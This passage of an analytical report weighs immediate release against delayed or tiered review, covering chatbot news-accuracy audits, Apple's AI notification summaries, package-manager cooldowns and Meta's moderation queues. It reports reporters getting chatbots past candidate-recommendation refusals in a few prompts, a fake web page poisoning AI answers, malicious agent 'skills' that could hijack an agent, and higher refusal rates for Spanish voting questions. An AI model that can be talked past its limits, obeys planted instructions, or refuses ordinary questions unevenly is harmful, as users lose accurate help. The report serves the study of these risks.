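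The high scores depend partly on the multiple-choice format. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the answer options. Average accuracy fell from 87% with the options to about 71% without them, and even the strongest chatbots lost 11 to 13 points. If a chatbot that scores 95% with options loses 12 points without them, it gets 17% of its answers wrong. In the earlier model, a 5% error rate justifies immediate release if a false answer does less than 19 times as much harm as a true one does good. At 17%, the limit is about five times. Immediate release can still be justified for sports results and celebrity news, but it is much harder to justify for medical or legal news.

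Accuracy was also lower in Hindi, at 79%, than in the other five services, where it was between 89% and 91%, and every chatbot did worst in Hindi. The chatbots could read Hindi well enough, but their searches often returned English pages that covered the same subject with different details. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have made English results more likely. BBC Hindi also carried more local stories, which the chatbots handled badly in every language, though this explains only part of the gap.

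Search failures, which caused over 70% of the errors, also limit what a quick automatic check could catch. In 32.7% of the 1,497 errors, the chatbot relied on a related page with different facts. A program that compares each answer with its source page would approve most of these answers because the two match.

Real users also misremember things, so the researchers altered some questions to include a false premise. One BBC story described the nine people killed in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The altered question asked who the six survivors were, and one of the options repeated the article's description of the dead. A sixth option said there was not enough information to answer. On 100 such questions, four chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary ones did much worse:

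| Chatbot | Noticed the false premise | Gave a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Claude and Gemini often detected the problem but still chose a wrong answer. The researchers designed these English questions to mislead, so the results don't measure how often chatbots mislead people in normal use. But they show that a company can't rely on a score of 95% on well-formed questions to predict how well its chatbot will handle confused ones.

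Other features of the audit could have raised or lowered the scores. BBC stories are easy to find on the web, but the BBC restricts AI companies' crawlers, which puts the companies that comply at a disadvantage. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and also scored highest, although it led Grok 4 by less than one point. The audit had no human comparison group. By June, when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue ran its test, all four companies had newer default models.

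### NewsGuard's tests with false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, runs a much harsher test. It takes false claims spreading online and records whether chatbots repeat them, debunk them or decline to answer. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of answers that repeated the falsehood rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard calls this a structural trade-off. It says that chatbots that had once cited the limits of their training data now searched the web and relied on unreliable pages.

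The remaining answers were debunks, and their share also rose. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) adds a result from one month before the end of that comparison, with 11 chatbots:

| Month | Repeated the falsehood | Declined to answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Whether answering more questions was worthwhile depends heavily on the month in which the comparison ends. Between August 2024 and August 2025, falsehoods rose by 17 points and debunks by 14, so answering more was worthwhile only if repeating a falsehood did less than about four-fifths as much harm as debunking one did good. If the comparison ends in July, debunks rose by 24 points and falsehoods by only two, so answering more was worthwhile unless a repeated falsehood did more than 12 times as much harm as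 a debunk did good. Almost all of the year's rise in repeated falsehoods came between July and August 2025. Each month's test uses its own set of claims, and some are harder than others.

The results also don't isolate the effect of refusing less. The companies added web search and loosened their refusals over the same period, and Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the two changes made chatbots more accurate on some prompts while amplifying falsehoods on others. Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later, according to The Decoder. It hadn't refused any claims in 2024, so something else must explain its decline. In the same August 2025 test, Claude repeated 10% of the claims and Gemini about 17%, so a chatbot can evidently answer nearly everything and still do far better than the average.

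The average improved somewhat in 2026. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts it at more than 28% for January, when NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten claims. It repeated the test in May but left the rate out of its announcement.

### Why the false-claim tests give higher error rates

A chatbot with an error rate of 28% on NewsGuard's test could have a much lower rate in everyday use, because most questions are not about a falsehood that is currently spreading. Suppose one question in a hundred is, and a chatbot gets 28% of those and 10% of all others wrong. Its overall error rate is then 10.2%. NewsGuard tests chatbots on the hardest questions, while the Stanford audit's main scores come from a sample with very few of them.

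The wording of the questions matters too. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, some of its prompts are neutral, some assume that the claim is true, and some imitate a person who wants to spread it. NewsGuard defends this mix by saying that all three kinds of user exist. That is reasonable, but the harm differs. A false answer to a neutral question misleads the person who asked, while a propagandist who asks for a false article already knows it's false, so the harm depends on whether anyone else reads it.

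Timing probably adds to the difficulty. NewsGuard tests each claim in the month it is spreading, when many pages may be repeating it and few refuting it. Chatbots do better on older controversies that fact checkers have covered thoroughly. When De la Fuente and colleagues asked six models leading questions in English about past election disputes, the models refuted the false claim 91% of the time. But five of the six failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting in North Carolina. Fact checks don't always solve the problem. Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several models both before and after publishing its own fact checks.

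Graders also disagree about what counts as an error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of chatbots' answers to election questions contained at least one factual error. In Gardner's test, also on elections, only 5.1% of all answers contained a clear factual error. The two studies used different questions and chatbots, but the size of the gap suggests that they also applied different standards. A long answer has more places for an error than a multiple-choice answer, and a strict grader will find more of them. Before using an error rate to decide whether to release answers at once, an operator therefore has to know which errors it includes and how much harm they do.

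### Chatbots compared with search engines

If refusing to answer sends people to a search engine, what they find there matters. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published by NPR in August 2026, reports a comparison NPR made with NewsGuard of six chatbots and four search engines. Researchers chose 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran, or their allies, had spread since December 2025, and asked each system a neutral and a leading question about each narrative. One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot pointed out the false premise.

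On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures to challenge the falsehood. By that measure, the AI summaries above search results failed most often, followed by pages of ordinary results and then the chatbots. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while Bing's debunked fewer than half.

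The comparison favored the search engines, because a results page failed only if all its relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. One good link was enough, even if few people would have clicked on it. The chatbots still did better, which supports the argument that refusing to answer can leave people worse off. But the researchers collected the data in mid-July, when some of the narratives were months old and NewsGuard had already fact-checked all of them. The results are therefore weak evidence about the first hours after a false story appears, when the case for waiting is strongest.

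A search engine that leaves out an AI summary still shows the links, so the user loses only some convenience, whereas a chatbot that declines to answer may leave the user with nothing. Search companies can therefore be more cautious with AI summaries, which performed poorly, and to some extent they are. Google showed summaries for 27 of the 30 questions, but Bing showed them for fewer than half. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions that Bing had got wrong, Bing stopped producing summaries for them.

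Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. It also said it had already updated some responses. Correcting the answers that journalists report is the narrowest form of post-release review. It helps the next person who asks about the same monastery, but not someone who asks about a falsehood that no journalist has tested.

### When there is only one source

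Immediate release can fail even when an AI system reads its source correctly. Thomas Germain's invented hot dog ranking, for example, reached AI answers within a day. He published his results in February 2026, and Google replied that it knew people were trying to game its systems and was working on the problem. The fake ranking harmed nobody, but a company could use the same method to get its own medical product recommended.

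The method works best on subjects that nobody else has written about. The political scientist Morgan Wack, whose working paper NPR cites, found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. On a well-covered subject, a single invented page is outnumbered by accurate ones.

When a claim has only one source, a chatbot could say so without delaying the answer. For example, it could say that the only source for the ranking is the website of the man who came first. ChatGPT did something similar in NPR's test when researchers asked how many people had signed a petition for Taiwan's president to resign. It answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. A reader can use such an answer immediately, whereas a number alone doesn't show whether one website or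 fifty support it.

### Apple's notification summaries

Apple's experience shows that AI summaries released at once can be wrong even when they draw on accurate news that an editor has checked. In late 2024, the company began using AI on iPhones to condense groups of notifications, including news alerts, into a line or two. In December, one summary of BBC alerts included the false claim, which the BBC had never reported, that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple, partly because the headline appeared to come from the BBC.

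Another summary misreported an accurate BBC alert, stating that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship when he had only won his semi-final. The statement became true later that day, when he won the final.

Apple first promised to make it clearer when AI had written a notification. In January 2025, it suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. They returned in September 2025 with iOS 26, a new version of the iPhone's software. Users now had to turn them on for news, and Apple warned on the setup screen that summarising could change the meaning of a headline and told users to verify the information.

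Review before release was no more practical here than for Politico's Report-Builder, because almost every user got a different summary. A correct summary saved the reader only a few seconds, since the original alert was short and had already arrived, but a false one could spread a serious claim about a real person under the BBC's name. With so little to gain, even a low error rate makes withdrawal the better choice. Under the terms of the feature's return, users now decide whether to use the summaries. They can judge how much they value the convenience, but they have no way of knowing how often the summaries are wrong. Users who follow the warning and check the original alert also lose most of the time that the summary saves.

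### Declining to answer

A system that declines to answer a question still responds at once, so abstention is a cautious form of immediate release. Elections have been the main example. In December 2023, Google announced that it would restrict the election questions its chatbot and experimental AI search would answer, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. Two months later, Anthropic announced a US trial in which election questions to Claude would bring up a link to the voting site TurboVote. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* found that before Britain's July 2024 general election, Gemini often declined to answer questions that ChatGPT generally answered.

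Companies had relaxed these limits by the 2026 midterms. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude as answering more questions about the vote. Instead of refusing some of these questions, OpenAI turned to information that others had checked. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out a plan to show live vote counts from the Associated Press, and voting locations and registration rules from the nonprofit Democracy Works. This lets a chatbot answer immediately with reviewed information, but only where an outside organisation already maintains reliable data, which is not the case for most breaking news.

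Chatbots still generally decline to recommend candidates, but users can get around this. When NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York, all of them refused at first. The reporters, posing as liberal and conservative voters, then said they were in a hurry, and after two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini gave them lists of candidates. OpenAI objected that NPR had deliberately sought this response and that most voters don't use ChatGPT that way. But being in a hurry is an ordinary reason to ask a chatbot, and a restriction that users can get past in two or three prompts offers little protection.

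Refusals also affect some users more than others. In Gardner's test, 32% of responses to voting questions in Spanish were refusals, errors or missing answers, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Spanish speakers also have fewer sources they can turn to in their own language, since only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. A company that measured only the accuracy of the answers its chatbot gave would miss this disparity, and could even raise its score by refusing more questions in the languages the chatbot handles worst.

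Answering "not yet established" should often serve users better than refusing, because it gives them information. Someone who asks for the death toll an hour after an earthquake learns that no reliable figure exists, and so has reason to distrust any figures on social media. The answer can also include what is known, such as the earthquake's time and place and which agency will publish the count. None of the tests described here compared the two responses directly, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

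The phrase "not yet established" is only right when the facts are unsettled. Arizona law set the deadline for correcting a signature, so a chatbot that called it "not yet established" would have misled voters in a new way. If the chatbot has found two conflicting dates, it should say so and link to the election office. De la Fuente and colleagues found that models often gave definite answers to questions about rules that had recently changed or that vary by place, and they recommend that developers train models to express more uncertainty about such rules.

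Where the warning appears also matters. In NPR's test, Meta AI answered a question about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to a French magazine, which had never reported it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no confirmation from either government, though putting that sentence first would have taken no extra time. Wack told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing, but of limited use if readers must scroll past repeated disinformation to reach them.

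Developers may have little incentive to make that change, because tests can penalise it. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it began with an accurate yes or no, or directly challenged the false premise. A chatbot that began with "this has not been confirmed" would probably have earned no more than the middle grade, "muddled", even if reliable reports had not yet settled the matter. Every ordinary question in the Stanford audit had a known answer, and abstaining could never score a point. A company that tunes its chatbot to do well on such tests will teach it to commit to an answer early, which is the most harmful habit in the first hours of a story.

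## Waiting a fixed time before using new material

A fixed hold can work with or without a reviewer. Live broadcasters often delay a programme by about seven seconds so that a producer can review it and cut a swear word before it goes out. Without a reviewer, the operator relies on other people to find and announce any faults during the hold.

Software packages are the best-documented case. Most programs include packages, which are code that other people published on a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A new version can be installed worldwide within seconds, as Nesbitt (2026) explains in *package managers need to cool down*, and nobody has to approve it first. Build systems, which assemble finished programs, often fetch the newest version automatically, and coding agents can run the same install commands. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes malicious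 releases entering build systems within minutes, before a person or a scanner has looked at them.

On 31 March 2026, an attacker took over the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a package with about 100 million downloads a week, and published two malicious versions. Google says they were gone from npm within three hours. That was long enough to affect OpenAI, which had to revoke the certificate that identifies its Mac apps as genuine, although it found no sign of misuse. OpenAI's *axios developer tool compromise* traces the incident to a misconfigured build process that, among other things, set no minimum age for new packages. After a later attack on npm packages, the company wrote in *our response to the tanstack npm supply chain attack* that it had sped up introducing such limits.

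### How a minimum age works

A package manager, the program that downloads packages, can be set to ignore any version younger than a minimum age. If the minimum is seven days, version 2.4.0 is a month old and version 2.4.1 came out yesterday, the package manager installs 2.4.0. If the registry removes 2.4.1 before it is seven days old, the project never receives it.

Waiting periods began as protection against broken software. npm lets authors withdraw a version within 72 hours, which can break projects that have already adopted it, so the update tool Renovate added a waiting period in 2019. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) give this history in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*. Security became the main motive in 2025, and most JavaScript and Python package managers now offer the setting. Rust's package manager, Cargo, will also add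 it as an option, according to *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* (Gooding, 2026).

Default waits differ widely. The package manager pnpm waits one day, and Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, waits three. Snyk, a security company, waits 21 days before proposing an upgrade. Microsoft's code editor VS Code waits two hours before updating an extension automatically. Before Dependabot had a default, Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular projects that used it and found that 135 had chosen to add a wait, most commonly seven days.

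Users can easily set a waiting period that doesn't work. Bun and pnpm use the same name for the setting, but Bun counts in seconds and pnpm in minutes, so a number that sets a one-week wait in pnpm sets a wait of less than three hours in Bun. An old version of pnpm ignored the setting without warning, as Nesbitt (2026) reports in *Package Manager Trends*. pnpm's current one-day default allows a version less than a day old when no older one fits, and the limit is strict only if users set it themselves.

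### How many attacks a hold would have stopped

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours and, where the removal time is known, for at most 2.5 days. A strict one-day hold would have kept out 36 of them. Three-day and seven-day holds would each have kept out 40, not counting the one release whose removal time is unknown.

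Other samples give lower figures:

| Sample | One day | Three days | Seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 releases published with stolen credentials (Santos-Grueiro) | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| 4,229 malicious npm versions, by time to a public warning (Santos-Grueiro) | 76% | between 76% and 83% | 83% |
| Ten attacks examined by William Woodruff (cited by Nesbitt) | not given | not given | 80% |
| 21 widely reported incidents (*Minimum Release Age*) | 29–33% | 38–48% | 52% |

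The last row comes from the exposure times listed in a blog post, *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*. It uses ranges because some of those times are vague, such as "~days". The list includes five incidents that no package setting could have prevented, such as the SolarWinds breach, in which attackers tampered with the company's own build process. A seven-day hold would have stopped 11 of the other 16 attacks, or 69%.

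The second row probably understates the benefit, because public warnings often appear after the registry has removed a version. The first row covers only well-documented attacks, mostly on popular packages that many people watch. A one-day hold therefore probably works against about three-quarters or more of attacks on established packages. Extending it to a week adds seven to ten percentage points in Santos-Grueiro's two samples.

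All these samples leave out undiscovered attacks, which a hold is least likely to stop. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool, came from someone who had spent two years earning its maintainer's trust. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023. An attacker who knows that many users wait a week can also write code that does nothing suspicious for the first eight days.

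### Why the wait is usually cheap

A single installation of a malicious package can steal every password on a machine, so the harm doesn't grow with views as it did in the earlier model. Let *s* be the share of malicious releases that others expose during the hold, and let *f* now be the share of an update's value that a user loses by waiting. The hold is worthwhile when

*psH* > (1 − *p*)*Bf*.

Suppose that a routine update loses 1% of its value if it arrives a week late, that a malicious release does 10,000 times as much harm as a good one does good, and that waiting a week exposes 83% of malicious releases. Waiting is then worthwhile if more than about one release in 830,000 is malicious. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company might accept a waiting rule even though almost all the releases it delays are harmless.

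In *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, Jurković (2026) describes one company's seven-day wait on new software releases, which blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days. The ones Jurković looked at were all normal releases of common tools. About six blocked downloads a day is a nuisance, but developers could keep working with the previous week's versions.

### If everyone waited

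If people discover malicious packages only by getting hacked, a hold protects those who wait at the expense of those who don't. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects to this on moral grounds: "I don't want my security to depend on someone else getting hacked first." It also makes a practical objection, that if everyone waited seven days, the first victims would appear on day eight and the hold would achieve nothing.

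Defenders of waiting reply that many of the people looking for malicious code never install it in a working system. Security companies scan new releases automatically, researchers open suspicious ones on isolated machines, and maintainers may notice a version they didn't publish. They can all do this while every ordinary user waits. GitHub makes this argument when it describes the three days as time for maintainers, researchers and scanners to find a problem.

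The disagreement depends on how many attacks scanners and researchers would catch if there were no victims to alert them. Suppose that 80% of malicious releases are discovered within a week, a quarter of them through victims' reports. If everybody waited, those reports would disappear, but the hold would still stop 60% of attacks. If nearly all the discoveries came from victims' reports, the hold would stop almost none. Neither Santos-Grueiro's data nor the list of 21 incidents shows who made each discovery, so the true figure could be anywhere in between.

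The free-rider essay favours a universal wait at the registry. New versions would enter a queue, where scanners and volunteer testers could examine them before anyone else could download them. The registry would also notify the maintainers, which could expose a stolen account before anyone was harmed. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already makes packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing edition. A queue at the registry would also protect developers who install a package by hand and forget to set a delay. But it would rely entirely on scanners, maintainers and volunteers, so the proposal assumes that they can find most attacks before there are any victims. The essay's author thinks automated scanners are getting good.

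### The PHP patches of October 2026

Waiting is dangerous when the new version fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by much of the web, released fixes for two flaws that let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. Both were rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity. *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that details had leaked before the planned announcement.

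*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first known attempt came on 17 October, before the patches appeared, and that mass activity began shortly after they did. With a working attack already public, security agencies told operators to patch immediately or take their systems offline, according to *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026). An operator who held all new software for three days would have stayed exposed until 24 October, and one who held it for seven days until 28 October. The early reports didn't establish how many organisations attackers had broken into, so the harm from those extra days is unknown.

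Package-age settings would not have delayed most of these patches, because operators usually get PHP itself from their operating system's supplier or a hosting company. A company-wide rule against new software would have delayed them. Many operators were slow even without such a rule. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes them spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed.

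### Exemptions and how attackers could use them

Most tools therefore let security fixes skip the wait. Dependabot's three-day wait does not apply to security updates. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait when the version a project is using has a published security warning. Ruby's package manager lets the user set the wait to zero for one installation.

An attacker can't use this kind of exemption just by calling a release a security fix, because the tool looks for a published warning about the old version. But an attacker who already controls a maintainer's account could wait for a genuine warning, or prompt one by reporting a real flaw, and then publish a malicious version that looks like the fix. If the tool lifts the hold for the whole package, users will install the malicious version at once. It is safer to exempt only the version that the warning names as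 fixed.

Software has trouble telling the two kinds of release apart. In 2023, a maintainer of the package semver published a genuine security fix, version 6.3.1, by hand instead of through the project's usual automated process. pnpm has an optional rule that rejects releases with weaker proof of origin than earlier ones, and it still blocks this fix as a "possible package takeover". Santos-Grueiro found 994 public projects that had exempted this exact version. Another 290 projects had exempted entire packages from the rule, which is riskier. For example, anyone who exempted all of axios to get the maintainers' version 0.30.3 would also have let in the attacker's 0.30.4.

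Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* concludes that a hold should only be a fallback, because it can't distinguish an urgent fix from an attack. Sonatype sells security tools that compete with waiting, but its point about urgent fixes is sound. A hold with exemptions still needs reviewers to judge whether a fix is genuine in a small number of cases.

### Waiting periods for AI sources

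Fixed holds carry over most easily to the instructions that AI agents load. Agents can download "skills", text files that explain how to do a task, and a malicious one could take control of an agent the first time the agent uses it. A guide to searching a website is still useful a week later, so waiting does little harm. The free-rider essay describes a shared store of such files that its author is building, where both a moderator and the agent's owner would review each upload before release.

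For news, the same wait would eliminate most of the value. If views halve every two hours, as in the earlier illustration, a one-day hold loses more than 99.9% of them. A search company could limit the hold to unknown sites and exempt established ones. VS Code similarly lets extensions from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI skip its two-hour delay.

A hold on unknown sites would have delayed Thomas Germain's invented hot dog ranking, but probably not stopped it. A scanner can look for code that sends passwords to a stranger, but it has no similar way to detect a false claim about a contest that nobody else has covered. The web also has no registry that removes false pages, so the ranking would still have been there a week later. Waiting works better for claims that attract attention, such as a fake election result, because journalists and officials are likely to refute them.

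The AI system also has to look for those refutations when the hold ends. A package manager checks which versions the registry offers at installation, so it won't find one that has been removed. An AI system that stores a page on Monday and uses that copy a week later would miss any correction made in between. Some AI search platforms take days to cite a new article, but that delay offers no protection unless someone uses the time to check for refutations.

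People who want to deceive the system could register a site early and let it age, or post on a large site that is already exempt. Honest newcomers would have to wait, including a residents' group that sets up a website during a flood.

### Waiting for a second source

An AI system could instead wait until a second, independent source reports the same thing. This wait has no fixed length. A second source may report a major event within minutes, but none would ever have reported the hot dog ranking.

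The benefit of waiting for a second report depends on whether it is independent of the first. Suppose 5% of first reports are false, and a second reporter working independently would make the same mistake 5% of the time. Then 0.25% of first reports would be both false and confirmed. If half of all second reports copy the first, that figure rises to about 2.6%, and waiting for confirmation stops only about half of the false reports.

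News sites often copy one another, so after the AP's false missile alert, a system that counted websites could have mistaken dozens of copies of one anonymous official's error for independent confirmation. Grouping near-identical pages, as Google does at indexing, catches word-for-word copies but can miss rewritten ones. To catch those, the system would have to trace each report to its origin and count the AP and every article that attributes the report to it as a single source. Rewrites that don't credit the AP would still be counted as separate sources.

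Some facts need only one source because that source decides them. A county election office decides when its polls close, and a fire service decides which streets to evacuate. A second report of an evacuation order would usually copy the first, so waiting for it would delay the warning to residents and add almost no information.

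## Sorting by risk: which items to review, and in what order

Tiered review gives items different amounts of checking according to their risk. Waiting for a second source makes sense for a report of a missile strike but not for an evacuation order, so a single rule for both will work badly for one of them. Wikipedia uses a simple form of tiered review by letting trusted editors skip the queue, and Meta and TikTok use it for billions of posts.

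The earlier model can show how much sorting might reduce losses. Suppose that 80% of items belong to a safe group, in which 0.5% are false, and 20% to a risky group, in which 20% are false. As before, a false item does 20 times as much harm as a true one does good, and 75% of views fall within the review time. The overall error rate is 4.4%, just under the 4.8% threshold, so a company with one rule for everything would lose less by releasing first and reviewing afterwards (an average of 0.66*B* per item) than by checking everything first (0.72*B*). If the company instead checks the risky group first and never reviews the safe group, the average loss falls to 0.20*B*, and reviewers check a fifth of the items.

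### How Meta and TikTok sort posts

Tiered review starts with a risk score, an estimate of how likely an item is to be wrong or harmful, sometimes weighted by how many people will see it. In the simplest version, the platform sets two thresholds. Software removes posts that score above the upper threshold, leaves up those that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to human reviewers.

Meta describes such a system in an explanation last updated in November 2024. Its software checks new posts on Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and Threads, and can clearly tell in most cases whether a post breaks the rules. People review posts whose sentiment is unclear, whose language is complex or whose images depend on context. Meta ranks these posts for review by how much harm they could do, how quickly people are sharing them and how likely they are to break the rules. Facebook's *How We Review Content*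 (2020) described the same three factors, and said that software might remove a post when it was "near-certain" of a violation. Reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them minor or plainly harmless.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) adds details from papers by the company's researchers. A post can enter the queue when a user reports it or software flags it. The system ranks posts by predicted views, severity and expected review time, then matches each one to a reviewer with the right skills, such as language. The reviewer can keep the post, remove it or transfer it to another queue.

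Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in the second quarter of 2023. To review every post, each reviewer would have had to judge about seven posts a second throughout the working day.

People are reviewing a smaller share of content. In a March 2026 statement reported by RTÉ, Meta said it would rely less on outside companies for moderation and give AI more of the work, such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, though people would still review some posts. Meta had recently begun testing tools built on large language models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). According to a June press headline in the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), AI has replaced 50% of human reviews.

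TikTok has automated even more of its enforcement. In the second half of 2025, its systems acted on 93.8% of violating content in the EU without human review, according to Global Dating Insights. Automated tools detected and took down 178 million (97%) of the 184 million videos TikTok removed worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, IT-Online reports.

### Tiers for AI answers

An AI search company could sort its answers in a similar way, by topic, source and reach. The topic largely determines how much harm an error does, and the source affects how likely an error is. The company would have to measure reach differently from platforms, because an answer written on demand has only one reader. It could count how many people ask the same question, or how many answers rely on the same page.

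The table gives some invented examples:

| Question | Main source | People asking | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who won last night's match? | The league's website | Many | Answer at once, without human review |
| Which streets are under an evacuation order? | The fire service | Many | Answer at once with the time of the order, and have a person check each update |
| How many people died in the earthquake? | One unknown website | Many | Answer that no reliable figure exists, and send the page to a reviewer |
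| Does this new supplement lower blood pressure? | The maker's website | Few | Answer that the only evidence comes from the maker |

The company should also consider the user's language, since chatbots in the Stanford audit made about twice as many errors in Hindi as in the other languages. A score based only on topic and source would miss this difference.

A platform mostly has to keep an uncertain post, remove it or send it to a human reviewer. An AI system can also handle an uncertain item by running another search, naming its source in the answer or abstaining, none of which uses a reviewer's time.

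The company also has to decide what users see while an item waits for review. Lykouris and Weng assume that software provisionally keeps or removes each post until a reviewer reaches it. An AI company could make that decision by applying the threshold from the earlier model to each answer separately. With the earlier numbers, the system should show a waiting answer if its risk of error is 2% and withhold it if the risk is 10%.

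### What fixed thresholds miss

Fixed thresholds direct reviewers to borderline items, but Lykouris and Weng point out that these are not always the most useful ones to review. In an invented group of posts, half do 0.1 units of harm an hour and half do 0.1 units of good. The average is exactly zero, so the group is as borderline as it can be. But if the software keeps all these posts, its mistakes cause only 0.05 units of harm an hour, averaged over every post in the group.

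In the other group, nine posts in ten do one unit of good an hour, and the tenth does five units of harm. The average post does 0.4 units of net good, so the software keeps them all, which allows an average of 0.5 units of harm per post per hour. Reviewing this group prevents ten times as much harm as reviewing the first, even though its average is further from the borderline. A usually reliable news site that occasionally publishes a dangerous falsehood might resemble this group.

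Fixed thresholds also don't adjust to the queue, so a post with a given score goes to review whether ten reviewers are free or a thousand posts are already waiting.

Lykouris and Weng therefore propose a rule that compares two losses. One is the loss from leaving the post to the software, which is the expected harm per period from its better guess, keep or remove, multiplied by the number of periods for which people will view the post. The other is the delay that the post would cause for others if it joined the queue. The rule estimates this delay from the number of posts of the same type already waiting. A post joins the queue when

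*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*.

Here *r* is the harm per period, *ℓ* is the post's lifetime in periods and *Q* is the number of similar posts waiting. The weight *β* makes the two sides comparable. Lykouris and Weng set it to 1/√(*Kℓ*ₘₐₓ), where *K* is the number of types of post and *ℓ*ₘₐₓ is the longest lifetime.

If there are four types and the longest lifetime is 25 hours, for example, *β* is 0.1. If the software's mistakes on a certain type cause two units of harm per post per hour for 25 hours, the left side is 0.1 × 2 × 25 = 5, and such a post joins the queue if no more than five similar ones are waiting. If the mistakes cause only 0.4 units an hour, the left side is 1, and the post joins only if there is at most one ahead of it. Without anyone adjusting a threshold, both posts get a review on a quiet night, while perhaps only the more harmful one does on a busy evening.

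When a reviewer becomes free, the system chooses the type of post with the longest queue, after adjusting for how quickly people can review that type. Within a type, the oldest post goes first.

### Software only, people only, or a balance of the two

Lykouris and Weng compare policies by how much more they lose than an idealised system that has the same number of reviewers but reviews every selected post immediately. They use one example to show how both extremes fail. One post arrives in each period, and the reviewer has an even chance of finishing a review in that time. The idealised system reviews half of the posts and leaves the rest to the software, so it loses half of *rℓ* per period.

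A software-only policy reviews nothing and loses *rℓ*, which is *rℓ*/2 more than the idealised system loses. A human-only policy sends every post to the reviewer, and the queue grows by about one post every two periods. Eventually, the reviewer spends all day on posts that people have stopped viewing. Lykouris and Weng prove that over a long enough time this policy loses at least *rℓ*/6 more than the idealised system.

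In both cases, the extra loss grows in proportion to the lifetime of a post. Under the balanced rule, it grows at most with the square root of the longest lifetime. If posts lived 100 times as long, the extra loss under either extreme policy in this example would be 100 times as large, while the balanced rule's upper limit would be only about 10 times as large. Lykouris and Weng also show that in some settings, no policy with a fixed, non-random rule for each queue length can avoid square-root growth.

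A fixed threshold can perform as badly as software alone. Unless it sends every post to review, it excludes at least one type of post. If every post that arrives is of that type, reviewers see none of them.

These results show how losses grow, but they don't measure how much a real platform would save. In a simulation, Lykouris and Weng repeatedly switched the number of reviewers between nine and two. The balanced rule performed close to the idealised system, while five policies that didn't account for the queue did much worse. But the simulation used artificial posts, and the balanced rule was given the typical harm of each type of post in advance.

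The model also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, that the platform knows how long people will view each post, and that a post does the same harm in every period. The last assumption fits news poorly. If views halve every two hours, a review that ends after four hours can prevent only a quarter of the harm. The rule would treat all of the harm as preventable and send too many posts to a slow queue.

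### How software learns from the items people review

Meta says it trains its software on every decision its reviewers make. But the software also helps choose what they review, so it can remain wrong about posts it never sends them.

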